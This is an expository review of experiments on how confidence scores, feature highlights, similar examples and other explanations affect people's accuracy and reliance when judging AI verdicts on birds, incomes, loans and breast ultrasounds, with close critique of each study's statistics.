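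There was no gain partly because two effects cancelled out. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less there because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

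Few participants used the explanations to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues coded 409 written accounts of how participants used the AI's information. Only 17 described using the explanation to test the AI's reasoning, while 29 described using it to skim the text faster. The share of participants who mentioned using the confidence score was the same with and without explanations.

The LSAT arguments would have been hard to use to check the AI's answers, because the researcher wrote a supporting argument for every option, right or wrong, in a similar tone and at a similar length. A wrong answer therefore came with about as good an argument as a right one. Better explanations of this kind are not obviously safer. On the reviews, accuracy was no higher with phrases that a person had picked as convincing than with the AI's own highlights.

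### Explaining both answers when the AI is unsure

In a pilot study, highlighting only the words that supported the AI's answer worked better when the AI was right, and highlighting the words for both answers worked better when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues could not know in advance which answers were wrong, so they used the AI's confidence instead. Their adaptive display explained only the AI's answer when confidence was high, and the top two answers when it was low.

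In one case the AI classified a negative book review as positive, with 62.7% confidence. The display highlighted the most positive and most negative sentences in different colours, so a reader who might have stopped at the praise also saw the complaint.

For the reviews, the cut-off was the AI's median confidence, about 89%, which divided the 50 cases in half:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
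| High confidence: one answer explained | 24 | 1 |
| Low confidence: both answers explained | 18 | 7 |

The cut-off caught seven of the AI's eight mistakes. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But in all three tasks, their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the verdict and score.

The table helps explain why. Even in the low-confidence half, the AI was right in 18 of 25 cases. A reviewer who rejected all 25 of these verdicts and accepted the rest would get 24 + 7 = 31 of the 50 reviews right, or 62%, compared with 84% for accepting everything. Extra doubt helps only if the reviewer can also tell which verdicts are wrong. Showing the evidence for both answers may prompt a closer look, but the reviewer still has to work out which answer is right. In the high-confidence half, the reviewer has to find one mistake among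 25 verdicts with nothing on the screen to raise suspicion.

Participants liked the adaptive display when a person had chosen the highlights. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw it rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the verdict and score. A designer who went by users' preferences would probably have picked the adaptive display without gaining any accuracy.

### Helping people understand the model

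Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, asked whether explanations might be good for something other than accuracy. They returned to the census data, doubled the income threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation, and recruited 112 crowdworkers. (The abstract of the journal version gives the number as 120, but its methods section also has 112.)

Papantonis and Belle chose cases according to how sure both people and the model were likely to be. They counted the model as unsure when its confidence was below 65% and sure when it was above 80%. For people, they picked cases that looked easy or hard and confirmed the choice with 15 pilot participants. This gave 56 cases in four equal groups, from "both sure" to "both unsure". They also fixed the model's accuracy at 75%, since its usual 82% was very high for lay people. Each participant practised on 12 cases with feedback and then judged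 16, four from each group, first alone and then with help.

The four displays were cumulative. One group saw only the verdict, and another also saw the confidence score. A third also saw how often each of the model's two possible answers was supposedly correct. The last group saw all of this plus two charts, one of the attributes behind the verdict in question and one of those that mattered to the model in general. The appendix to the preprint gives the results:

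| Display | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Gain (points) | Gain when the person was unsure and the model sure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 70.5% | 77.9% | 7.4 | 22.3 |
| Plus confidence score | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Plus record for each answer | 77.6% | 79.9% | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Plus explanations | 76.7% | 78.3% | 1.6 | 8.0 |

Papantonis and Belle conclude that a confidence score is enough to improve accuracy, mainly because final accuracy was significantly above the model's 75% in every group except the one that saw only the verdict. But that group's 95% interval, 74.7% to 80.8%, barely included 75%, and the group with the score did only 0.6 points better. A safer conclusion is that nothing added to the verdict changed final accuracy by much. The intervals extend 3 or 4 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

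The gains get smaller further down the table mainly because the later groups gave better first answers and had less room to improve. People received help only after their first answer, so it can't have improved that answer directly. The difference in first answers may be due to chance or to practice with the fuller displays. People in the explanation group also had to pass a short quiz on reading the charts, which may have screened out less attentive participants.

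When both the person and the model were sure, accuracy fell by 5.4 points in the explanation group. The journal version, *Why not both?* (2025), suggests over-reliance or information overload as possible causes. But accuracy fell by the same amount in the group that saw everything except the explanations, so the explanations probably did not cause the drop.

Explanations made a clearer difference in a nine-question test about the model. People who had seen them were better at identifying which attributes mattered, which change to a person's profile would reverse the model's prediction, and what the model would predict for someone new. When asked which attribute had mattered most for one particular person, 64.3% of them answered correctly, compared with nobody in the other three groups. Random guessing should have produced a few correct answers in those groups, so one of the wrong options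 probably misled people.

Some of this advantage is unsurprising, because the charts showed which attributes mattered, though the questions about flipping and predicting verdicts required more than reading the charts. But the explanation group's better understanding of the model did not make them better at spotting its errors. On the two questions that asked whether a given verdict was correct, they did no better than people who had seen only verdicts.

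### An interaction for each outcome

Papantonis and Belle call the effects of the score and explanations complementary, meaning that the two help with different things. This is different from a positive interaction, which their study could not measure because it had no group that saw explanations without a score. Bansal and colleagues also lacked such a group, but a later experiment with medical students tests explanations with and without probabilities.

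Such a design would produce a separate interaction for each outcome, and these can differ. Suppose that an experiment with all four displays gave these results:

| Invented outcome | Neither aid | Score | Explanations | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions correct, in % | 70 | 76 | 74 | 76 | −4 |
| Questions about the model correct, of 9 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

When reviewers see the confidence score, explanations don't improve accuracy further, but they help reviewers understand the model as much as they would without the score. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects verdicts could therefore do without explanations, but one who also has to report what is wrong with the model, or decide whether to keep using it, might need them.

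### When the score points the wrong way

A score can make reasons unnecessary only if it predicts the AI's errors well. Zhang and colleagues checked that their scores matched how often the model was right. Bansal and colleagues found that their AI's raw scores were poor and corrected them before the experiment. Both studies therefore tested reasons or charts against scores that were better than those many reviewers will have.

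Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied misleading confidence scores. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering alone, participants saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right on half the puzzles. In eight puzzles the label was helpful, with high confidence in a correct answer or low confidence in a wrong one. In seven it was misleading, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a correct one. In the other five it was medium.

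Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. Low AI confidence was especially harmful when the AI's answer was correct. People who had started with a wrong answer then stayed wrong far more often than they corrected themselves (odds ratio 6.29), whereas with high AI confidence they corrected themselves more often than not (0.54). People who had started with the right answer usually kept it, but they were more likely to abandon it if the AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

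Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", although calibration normally describes a whole set of cases. A system is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are right. The other 30% are wrong despite fairly high confidence, and this is no fault in the score. The experiment therefore shows how much harm a score can do in the individual cases where it misleads, not how a well-calibrated AI compares with a badly calibrated one. Even a well-calibrated AI will have some misleading cases. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two sets contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order.

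Papantonis and Belle may have accidentally shown their participants misleading figures. Participants read on the screen that the model was correct 91% of the time when it predicted an income below $100,000, and 59% of the time when it predicted one above. But the paper describes these figures as recall, which is the share of people in each income group whom the model classifies correctly. Half the cases in the experiment were high earners. A model with these recalls would, on average, correctly label 45.5 of 50 low earners and 29.5 of 50 high earners, which matches the 75% total accuracy that Papantonis and Belle had fixed. It would label the other 4.5 low earners as high and the other 20.5 high earners as low. Its "low" predictions would then be right only 69% of the time (45.5 of 66) and its "high" predictions 87% of the time (29.5 of 34), so the "high" predictions would be more reliable,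 the opposite of what participants read.

The participants' behaviour fits this reading. When they were unsure and the model was sure, those who saw these figures switched to a "low" verdict in 89% of cases, compared with 60% for those who saw only the score. For "high" verdicts, the rates were 41% and 57%. Across all cases, the answers participants switched to were right 58% of the time with these figures and 67% with only the score. There were few switches, but the added figures seem to have changed how people used the score, probably for the worse.

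Warning reviewers that an AI's confidence scores are unreliable doesn't tell them which verdicts to doubt. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), telling participants about the mismatch between the AI's confidence and its accuracy helped them understand the problem, but it also made them trust the AI less and reject more of its correct advice. Their decisions were no better overall.

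### What a reason has to add

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments mostly tested explanations that could add little to the confidence score. To be useful, an explanation would have to help people tell the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones among cases with the same score.

Suppose the newspaper's fact-checker gives 100 verdicts with 81% confidence, and 81 of them are right. A reviewer who sees only the score can't tell which are wrong, so the best strategy is to accept them all. Now suppose each verdict comes with the past case it was based on, and 16 of these cases are plainly poor analogies, like the bus line in the tram example. If 12 of those 16 verdicts are wrong, a reviewer who rejects all 16 and accepts the rest makes 89 right decisions, 77 correct acceptances and 12 correct rejections. If poor analogies are as common among right verdicts as among wrong ones,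 noticing them doesn't help.

Knowing something the AI doesn't know does not always help a reviewer. In half of the groups in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, participants knew each person's marital status but the AI did not, and a note on the screen told them so. This extra knowledge made no significant difference to how often they followed the AI or to the benefit of the confidence score. Marital status was the model's most important attribute, but removing it lowered accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so participants had little to add.

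Explanations can also change how people judge their own ability. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, some participants received explanations of an AI's overall logic before deciding which tasks to hand over to it. They became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the explanation showed that the AI's logic differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. A confidence score describes only how likely the AI is to be right, so it can't correct a person's estimate of their own accuracy.

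A single confidence score also doesn't show where in an image the AI found a possible defect. In *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), factory workers made 9,600 judgements about whether electronic products had defects. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. The display with the heatmap was more useful. An experienced worker can check the coloured area for a defect, but it is much harder to check a judgement about a beer review by looking at a highlighted adjective.

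An explanation can both inform people and persuade them. Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, had 200 people classify prices with help from an AI, with or without an explanation of which features mattered. The explanations directly reduced harmful use of the AI's advice, but they also made people think the AI was more competent and changed whom they held responsible for the decision.

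## Identifying birds: feature highlights combined with similar examples

Feature highlights show a reviewer what mattered in a case but give them nothing to compare it with. Retrieved examples provide a comparison, but the reviewer still has to work out which similarities matter. Adding highlights to the examples might make up for both weaknesses, as people who have used the two aids separately have suggested.

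### Why the combination looked promising

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud while deciding whether to follow an AI. Half predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with an AI that was right on 10. For eight cases they saw which features had influenced the AI's prediction, as a bar chart or as coloured words, and for the other eight they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data.

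| Task | Alone | AI with features | AI with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Each example came with the correct answer and the AI's own prediction, so participants could see where the AI had been wrong on similar cases. In 23 decisions, the AI had been wrong on both examples. It was wrong again in all 23, and participants decided correctly in 20. The feature displays gave no such clear warning of errors, and when the AI was wrong, participants did worse with them than they had alone. Chen and colleagues ask readers to treat these numbers as exploratory because the sample was small.

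Participants still differed on which aid they preferred. Eleven preferred the features, often because they were quicker to take in, but seven of those eleven had made better decisions with the examples. When the researchers asked for improvements, one participant suggested highlighting the keywords in the examples, and another wanted to see which features the examples shared with the case. Such a display might be as easy to read as highlights and as useful as examples, but the study didn't test one.

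### Four groups and twelve birds

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested the combination on 274 people, mostly psychology students and crowdworkers. Participants named the bird species in each of 12 photographs, with a reference picture of each species available. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12, roughly matching people's accuracy in a pilot.

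Each participant saw one of four displays, assigned at random. The first showed only the AI's suggestion. The second added highlights from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to the AI's answer. The third instead added the two training photographs that were most similar according to the AI's internal features. The fourth showed the same two photographs with SHAP highlights on them.

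Casolin and colleagues left the examples unlabeled to compare the formats on equal terms, since labels would have given participants information that the highlights did not contain. That choice was reasonable, but labels were what had warned Chen and colleagues' participants of the AI's mistakes. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) points to the same detail to explain why Chen and colleagues found examples better than features while another study found the opposite. The other study showed a single similar case, not several examples that revealed whether the AI had been correct.

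### Two measures of reliance

Because participants answered before and after the advice, the experiment could separate two skills. Casolin and colleagues took their measures from earlier work by Max Schemmer and colleagues:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept ÷ cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

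Higher scores are better on both AI reliance and self-reliance. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who never changes an answer scores the reverse. In the tram example, an editor who first judged the passenger figure true and kept that answer after the AI called it false would raise their self-reliance score.

Casolin and colleagues calculated each person's scores and then averaged them across people. Pooling all the cases would have given some people more weight than others. Suppose one person has a single chance to switch to correct advice and doesn't take it, while another has two chances and takes both. Pooling gives 2/3, but averaging their scores gives 1/2.

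However, each person's score is based on very few cases. Someone who gets 60% of first answers right would have about three cases for each measure. Some participants had none, and Casolin and colleagues scored them at 50%, which moves the group averages towards 50%.

### The interaction in the bird data

The published averages are enough to work out an interaction for each outcome:

| Outcome | Neither aid | Highlights | Examples | Both | Interaction (points) |
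|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative self-reliance | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% | −1.5 |
| Relative AI reliance | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% | +9.4 |
| Gain in accuracy from first to final answer (points) | 7.2 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 5.5 | +1.3 |

Self-reliance was 5.1 points lower with highlights and 9.5 points lower with examples than with no explanation. The combined display lowered it by 16.1 points, compared with the 14.6 expected if the two harms added up. The interaction is therefore close to zero, as in the invented case of two harmful aids, yet the combined display had the lowest self-reliance of the four. When the AI was wrong, people who saw both explanations gave up a correct answer about 27% of the time, compared with 11% for people who saw no explanation.

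Highlights alone lowered the AI reliance score by 8.0 points, and examples alone raised it by 7.9. Added together, these effects would nearly cancel out, but the combined display raised the score by 9.3 points. Highlights might confuse people on their own but make sense on an example.

The data are too noisy for that conclusion. Casolin and colleagues don't report the group sizes, but their standard deviations and test statistics imply groups of 65, 71, 70 and 68, a total of 274. With these sizes, the interaction has a standard error of 6.8 points for self-reliance (95% interval about −15 to +12) and 8.0 points for AI reliance (about −6 to +25). The harms to self-reliance may have added up almost exactly, as they do in the averages, but the experiment can't rule out an interaction larger than the effect of either aid.

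Self-reliance was 6.6 points lower with the combination than with examples alone, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from −17 to +4. A serious loss from adding the highlights is quite possible, and so is a small benefit. Casolin and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the combination was no more beneficial or detrimental than its components.

The experiment gives better evidence about examples in general, because two of the four groups saw them. These two groups' combined self-reliance was 1.0 to 24.6 points lower than that of the group without explanations (95% interval). Their combined AI reliance was 0.3 to 32.9 points higher than the highlights group's (99% interval). Examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI, whether or not it was right.

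This is hard to see in the accuracy figures because extra switches to correct advice offset extra switches to wrong advice. Final accuracy was between 63.4% and 66.9% in all four groups. Each group was more accurate on average than both the AI and its own first answers, so each achieved complementary performance. But most of the improvement came from people who were initially less accurate than the AI. Among the stronger participants, only those without explanations showed a statistically detectable improvement, and the evidence for it was weak.

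The way the AI chose examples may explain why people followed its mistakes. For 10 of the 12 photographs, both examples belonged to the species the AI had suggested. When the AI was wrong, participants therefore usually saw two pictures of the wrong species, chosen because they resembled the bird in the photograph. Without labels or a record of the AI's mistakes, such pictures look like support for the suggestion.

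### An integrated display

Participants in the highlights group saw highlights on the photograph they were trying to identify. Casolin and colleagues gave the combined group highlighted examples, which neither single-aid group saw, so the combined display was not simply the two single aids side by side. The quizbowl experiment had a similar problem, because highlights appeared in the evidence only when players had both aids.

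The calculated interaction therefore mixes the effect of combining two aids with the effect of highlighting the examples. Separating these effects would have required another group that saw a highlighted photograph next to plain examples. A designer can use the result as a rough guide to highlighted examples, but it is weak evidence of how the original two aids would work together.

Casolin and colleagues suspect that the combined display overloaded people. SHAP marked similar features on all the pictures, such as the same part of the bird, so the combination mostly repeated information in a new form. Overload is plausible, but they did not measure mental effort. Persuasion could equally explain the lower self-reliance, if people took matching highlights as a sign that the birds were the same species.

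### Predicting the AI's answers

In the second part of the experiment, participants predicted the AI's answers for four new photographs. They no longer saw its suggestion, only the explanation for it. The AI was right on two photographs and wrong on two. In each pair, one photograph had a high-quality explanation, meaning that both examples belonged to the species the AI named, and the other had a low-quality explanation, meaning that only one did. Casolin and colleagues graded the highlights for a photograph by the same rule.

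When the AI was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, people who saw examples were 33.6 points better at predicting its answer than people who saw only highlights. When the AI was right and the explanation was low-quality, they were 29.1 points worse. Both estimates are uncertain by more than 20 points either way, and each comparison uses a single photograph. Casolin and colleagues pooled the people who saw only examples with those who saw both examples and highlights, so these comparisons can't show what the combination added.

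The groups that saw examples were better at predicting the AI's wrong answers in the second part, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers in the first part. Casolin and colleagues point out that a participant could work out what the AI would say without knowing why. Matching the two examples to a reference picture would often have been enough. Similarly, in Papantonis and Belle's census study, explanations improved people's understanding of the model but not their ability to spot its errors.

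### Boxes that link a bird to its examples

An earlier experiment on birds seems to contradict these results. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) showed people a photograph, the AI's species label with a confidence score, and up to five similar photographs of that species. Participants accepted or rejected the label. Some also saw boxes that paired small patches of the photograph with matching patches in the examples, such as one bird's head with another's.

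The researchers tested this with two classifiers that match patches in different ways, with about 60 people per display. The AI was right on half the photographs. The table gives the published accuracy, along with other figures that follow from the published accuracy and rejection rates:

| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1, examples | 93% | 39% | 65.7% | 1.17 |
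| Classifier 1, examples with boxes | 86% | 53% | 69.7% | 1.17 |
| Classifier 2, examples | 93% | 35% | 64.1% | 1.09 |
| Classifier 2, examples with boxes | 85% | 50% | 67.6% | 1.04 |

With both classifiers, the boxes significantly improved accuracy and helped people catch far more of the AI's errors, but people also rejected more of its correct labels. The last column gives d′, a measure from signal detection theory that converts the first two percentages into positions on a normal curve and adds them. It rises when people get better at telling right labels from wrong ones, and stays about the same when they just reject more of both. The boxes left d′ almost unchanged, so their main effect was probably to make people more sceptical.

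Extra scepticism helps when half the labels are wrong, but the first classifier is normally right on about 83% of the birds in this collection. If people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates as in the experiment, their accuracy would be 84% with plain examples and 81% with boxes. The boxes could still be worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. On photographs of everyday objects and animals, the boxes made no significant difference to accuracy.

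Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people became suspicious when boxes fell on the background or uninformative patches. The boxes also showed which patch the AI had matched with which. With SHAP's colouring of the examples, participants had to find the matches themselves. This could explain why highlighted examples encouraged doubt in one experiment and possibly deference in the other. The tasks also differed, since rejecting a label is easier than naming the right species.

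### Related displays

Several other experiments tested related displays, but none used the same four groups. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, showed 163 people 24 of an AI's mistakes, each with a similar training image. Half the explanations also had a box around the most important region. Some mistakes were ambiguous, such as labelling a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon". For these, in one of two sets of images, the box raised people's rating of the AI's correctness from 2.83 to 3.04 out of 5. The direction fits Casolin and colleagues' finding, but Kenny and colleagues picked out the ambiguous cases after seeing the ratings, and the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test. They also argue that the higher rating is reasonable, since the picture did contain a lemon.

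Letting people choose the highlights has not solved the problem either. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let machine-learning experts choose which patches of a bird photograph the AI should use, then showed them its new answer and examples. The experts judged the AI's original label correctly 73.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% when the highlights were fixed. In both conditions they caught only about 60% of its errors. When the AI repeated a wrong answer after an expert had chosen new patches, they caught the error only 53% of the time, perhaps because the repetition looked like confirmation.

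A highlight on an example can also misrepresent what the AI used. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) examined image classifiers that justify an answer by matching parts of a photograph to typical parts of a species. When one such classifier, ProtoViT, had to process each part without the rest of the image, its accuracy on birds fell from 82.5% to 0.7%, which shows that its decisions had depended on information from elsewhere in the picture. A reviewer who carefully compares two highlighted beaks may therefore be checking something that had little to do with the classifier's answer. In the paper's pilot, 33 participants picked the correct species from four options 39.4% of the time with ProtoViT's matched parts and 40.4% with an ordinary heatmap, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

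Some of Chen and colleagues' participants had suggested showing how much each difference between the case and an example mattered. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built such a display for predictions such as house prices, modelled on how estate agents value a home. If a similar house sold for $500,000 but is smaller and closer to the centre than the one being valued, the display might add $10,000 for the extra space and subtract $15,000 for the longer distance, giving an estimate of $495,000. It adjusts one feature at a time, following the AI's own predictions at each step. People were more accurate with it than with unadjusted examples or with simpler adjustments that assume a constant price per unit. The feature information explains the gap between the example and the case, which a reviewer would otherwise have to estimate.

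## Loan and breast-cancer decisions: explanations and mental effort

When people do worse with a fuller display than with a simpler one, researchers often suspect that the fuller display overloaded them. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggested this for the novices' quizbowl results, and Casolin and colleagues for the highlighted bird photographs, but neither experiment measured mental effort. Two other experiments did, one with clinicians diagnosing breast tumours and one with people judging loan applications.

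### Three ways a display can cost effort

The idea of overload comes from cognitive load theory, which educational psychologists use to explain why some teaching materials work better than others. *Managing Split-attention and Redundancy in Multimedia Instruction* (Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller, 1999) starts from the difference between working memory and long-term memory. Working memory holds what a person is thinking about and can deal with only a few items at once. Long-term memory has no such limit, and it stores knowledge in schemas, which are organised patterns that let a person treat many items as one. A radiologist who recognises a typical cyst at a glance has a schema for it, while a student has to keep its outline, shading and edges in mind separately.

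The redundancy effect is the harm that comes from repeating information. In one of Kalyuga and colleagues' experiments, 34 trade apprentices learned to read a diagram of how solder melts. One group read the explanation on the screen, another heard it through headphones, and a third got both. Hearing the explanation worked better than reading it, but the advantage disappeared when the same words were also on the screen. Apprentices who got both had to match two versions of the text, which taught them nothing new. In *Cognitive Load Factors Moderating the Redundancy Effect in Multimedia Learning*, Kalyuga (2011) advises designers to leave out the redundant source when people can understand each source without the other.

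Split attention arises when two pieces of information must be understood together but are shown apart, so the reader has to hold one in mind while searching for the other. Placing them together removes the search, and matching colours can too. In their second experiment, Kalyuga and colleagues used the same colour for matching parts of a wiring diagram and its text, which helped people learn.

Expertise reversal means that help novices need can burden experts. For example, a novice may need the text beside a diagram to follow it, while an expert can understand the diagram alone but still spends effort on the redundant text.

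If two aids repeat each other, the redundancy effect predicts that showing both will do worse than showing only the better one. This is a stronger claim than saying that their benefits overlap, since overlapping aids can still be worth showing together. The split-attention effect predicts a loss that a better layout would fix. If an editor has to search a 90-page annual report for the tram's passenger count, the remedy is to put the relevant line next to the claim rather than to remove aids.

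Expertise reversal predicts that a combination of explanations that helps novices will hinder experts. In quizbowl, experts, not novices, gained from combining highlights with evidence. This doesn't refute the prediction, because expertise reversal concerns help that repeats what experts already know, and the evidence often contained information that was new to them.

These predictions come from experiments on learning, which test what people can do after studying some material. A reviewer decides while the display is still on screen, so the theory may not apply in the same way.

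### Four levels of help for clinicians

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured effort in 28 healthcare professionals in the United States, most of them radiologists. The participants classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images alone, then ten more at each of four levels of AI help:

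1. the AI's diagnosis
2. the diagnosis and a probability for each of the three possible answers
3. all of this and the estimated location of any tumour
4. all of this, with the location divided into areas of high and low confidence

Each level added a new aid to all the earlier ones, so nobody saw a location without the probabilities. The experiment can therefore show what happened with each addition, but not whether any two aids interacted.

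The AI was about 81% accurate. After each level, participants answered one question about how mentally demanding the task was and another about how stressed they felt. A companion paper by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, covers accuracy, trust and time. The table shows how each level differed from level 1, with an asterisk where p was below .05:

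| Outcome | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses (percentage points) | +0.5 | −7.3* | −6.8* |
| Trust (5-point scale) | −0.05 | +0.06 | −0.15 |
| Mental demand (5-point scale) | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Stress (5-point scale) | +0.21 | +0.39* | +0.21 |
| Time per image | +21% | +3% | +55%* |

Clinicians were more accurate with every level of AI help than alone. When they saw only the AI's diagnosis, they diagnosed 73.6% of the images correctly. Adding probabilities made little difference, but accuracy fell by about 7 points once the display included a location. Clinicians also found the AI harder to understand at level 4 than at level 1, and they agreed with it less.

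Accuracy fell at level 3, where clinicians reported the least mental demand and took hardly any longer than at level 1. If overload had caused the loss, effort should have risen there. Clinicians took much longer at level 4 but were no less accurate than at level 3. Rezaeian and colleagues' estimate of mental demand is slightly lower for level 4 than for the bare diagnosis, although they write that level 4 increased demand. The 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.2, so a large increase in reported demand is unlikely.

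Stress fits the overload account better, because it rose significantly at level 3. However, a single p-value of .015 among six comparisons of demand and stress is weak evidence. The difference in stress between levels 3 and 4 is also small enough to be noise.

The experiment had no novices, so it can't test expertise reversal. Older clinicians found the work less demanding overall, but that doesn't show whether the extra aids burdened them more or less than they burdened younger ones.

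Rezaeian and colleagues also compared images on which the AI was at least 90% confident with those on which it was less confident. When clinicians saw a low confidence score, they trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no score. High scores increased trust by only 0.10 points, which was not significant (p = .169), although the paper's abstract says that they substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance.

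The evidence for over-reliance is a drop in accuracy, but the published figures for that drop are inconsistent. A 1.5-point drop with high confidence scores is listed as significant and an 8.7-point drop with low scores as not significant, although the estimates for other outcomes are about equally precise in both groups. Swapping the two estimates would resolve this and leave the significant drop with high scores. Swapping the two p-values would also resolve it, but the significant drop would then be with low scores, so it is unclear whether high confidence did any harm.

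### What a fixed order hides

Every clinician went through the levels in the same order, so level 4 always came after 40 other images. A difference between levels could therefore come from the display, but also from practice, tiredness or a changing opinion of the AI.

If practice lowered the mental-demand rating by 0.2 points per level, it would have lowered it by 0.6 points by level 4. The observed change was only −0.11, so the fuller display would have added about 0.5 points. If practice had no effect, the display added no demand. The data fit both accounts equally well. Similarly, tiredness could explain the loss of accuracy at levels 3 and 4, and practice could explain some of the improvement over working alone.

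The images raise a similar problem. If each level had its own ten images, a harder set could be mistaken for a worse display. If the images were repeated, clinicians could have remembered them. At level 3 they agreed with the AI about as often as at level 1, but made fewer correct decisions. One would expect this if the AI had made more mistakes on the ten images at that level.

Rezaeian and colleagues call their design an interrupted time series. Researchers using this design usually take many measurements before each change so they can estimate the existing trend. Here clinicians rated their effort only once per level, which is too few ratings to estimate a trend. Comparing each clinician with themselves was sensible with only 28 people, but varying the order of the levels between clinicians would have kept that advantage and balanced out the effects of practice and tiredness.

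### Loan applications with one explanation at a time

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) avoided the problem by giving each of 288 participants only one display. Most knew little about lending. The participants practised on eight loan applications with feedback, then accepted or rejected eight more and rated the difficulty of each decision from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult).

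One group had no AI help. Another saw the AI's verdict, its confidence in that verdict and its accuracy on test data, which was 83%. The other four groups saw the same information and one explanation:

- the three most similar past applications, with the AI's prediction for each
- a bar chart of how much each attribute counted for or against the verdict
- an if-then rule that nearly always leads to the AI's verdict
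- three counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the application that would have received the opposite verdict

No group saw two of these styles together, and every group that saw an explanation also saw the confidence score. As with the clinicians, the design can't show whether the aids interact.

None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly. Counterfactuals came closest when compared with no AI help (p = .015, against a threshold of .01). No display differed significantly from any other in direct comparisons. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so adding an explanation to the AI information could still have had a moderate effect.

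In a follow-up analysis, Cau and Spano separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. Compared with having no AI help, counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 where the AI was wrong, but by only 0.03 (0.87 − 0.84) where it was right. These results seem at odds with their conclusion that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct verdicts and made those decisions less demanding.

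The result for effort is also ambiguous. The effect of counterfactuals on rated difficulty was 0.48 points lower when the AI was right than when it was wrong, which could mean that they made cases easier when it was right or harder when it was wrong.

The AI's confidence made a much clearer difference. When it was high, the odds that people agreed with the AI more than tripled, and they rated the decisions 0.41 points easier. The results for individual loans show how little this ease had to do with being right:

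| AI's verdict | AI's confidence | Number of loans | People who followed the AI | Average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 2 | 88% | 3.1–3.3 |
| Right | Low | 3 | 57% | 3.7–3.8 |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 79% | 3.3–3.4 |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72% | 3.5 |

Cau and Spano deliberately chose loans that the AI often got wrong, so it was right on only five of the eight. People followed 77% of its wrong verdicts and 69% of its right ones. Their decisions were correct 52% of the time, close to guessing and worse than the AI's 62.5%. People found two of the loans equally easy, even though 85% decided correctly on one and only 15% on the other.

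A confident verdict may make a decision feel easy because people stop thinking about it. If so, a display that lowers reported effort could worsen over-reliance. However, the confidence scores may not fully explain the lower effort, because the loans a model is confident about may also look more clear-cut to people.

### Do people who enjoy thinking cope better?

If fuller displays fail because they demand mental effort, they should hinder people less when those people enjoy such effort. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it by asking, for instance, whether someone prefers complex problems to simple ones. Cau and Spano divided their participants at the median score.

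Among people who saw explanations, those with high and low need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the decisions. The 95% interval for the difference in difficulty runs from about −0.3 to +0.2 points. Using exact need-for-cognition scores instead of two groups gave the same result. Both groups said that the application had mattered most to their decisions, then the explanation, then the AI's verdict, confidence and accuracy.

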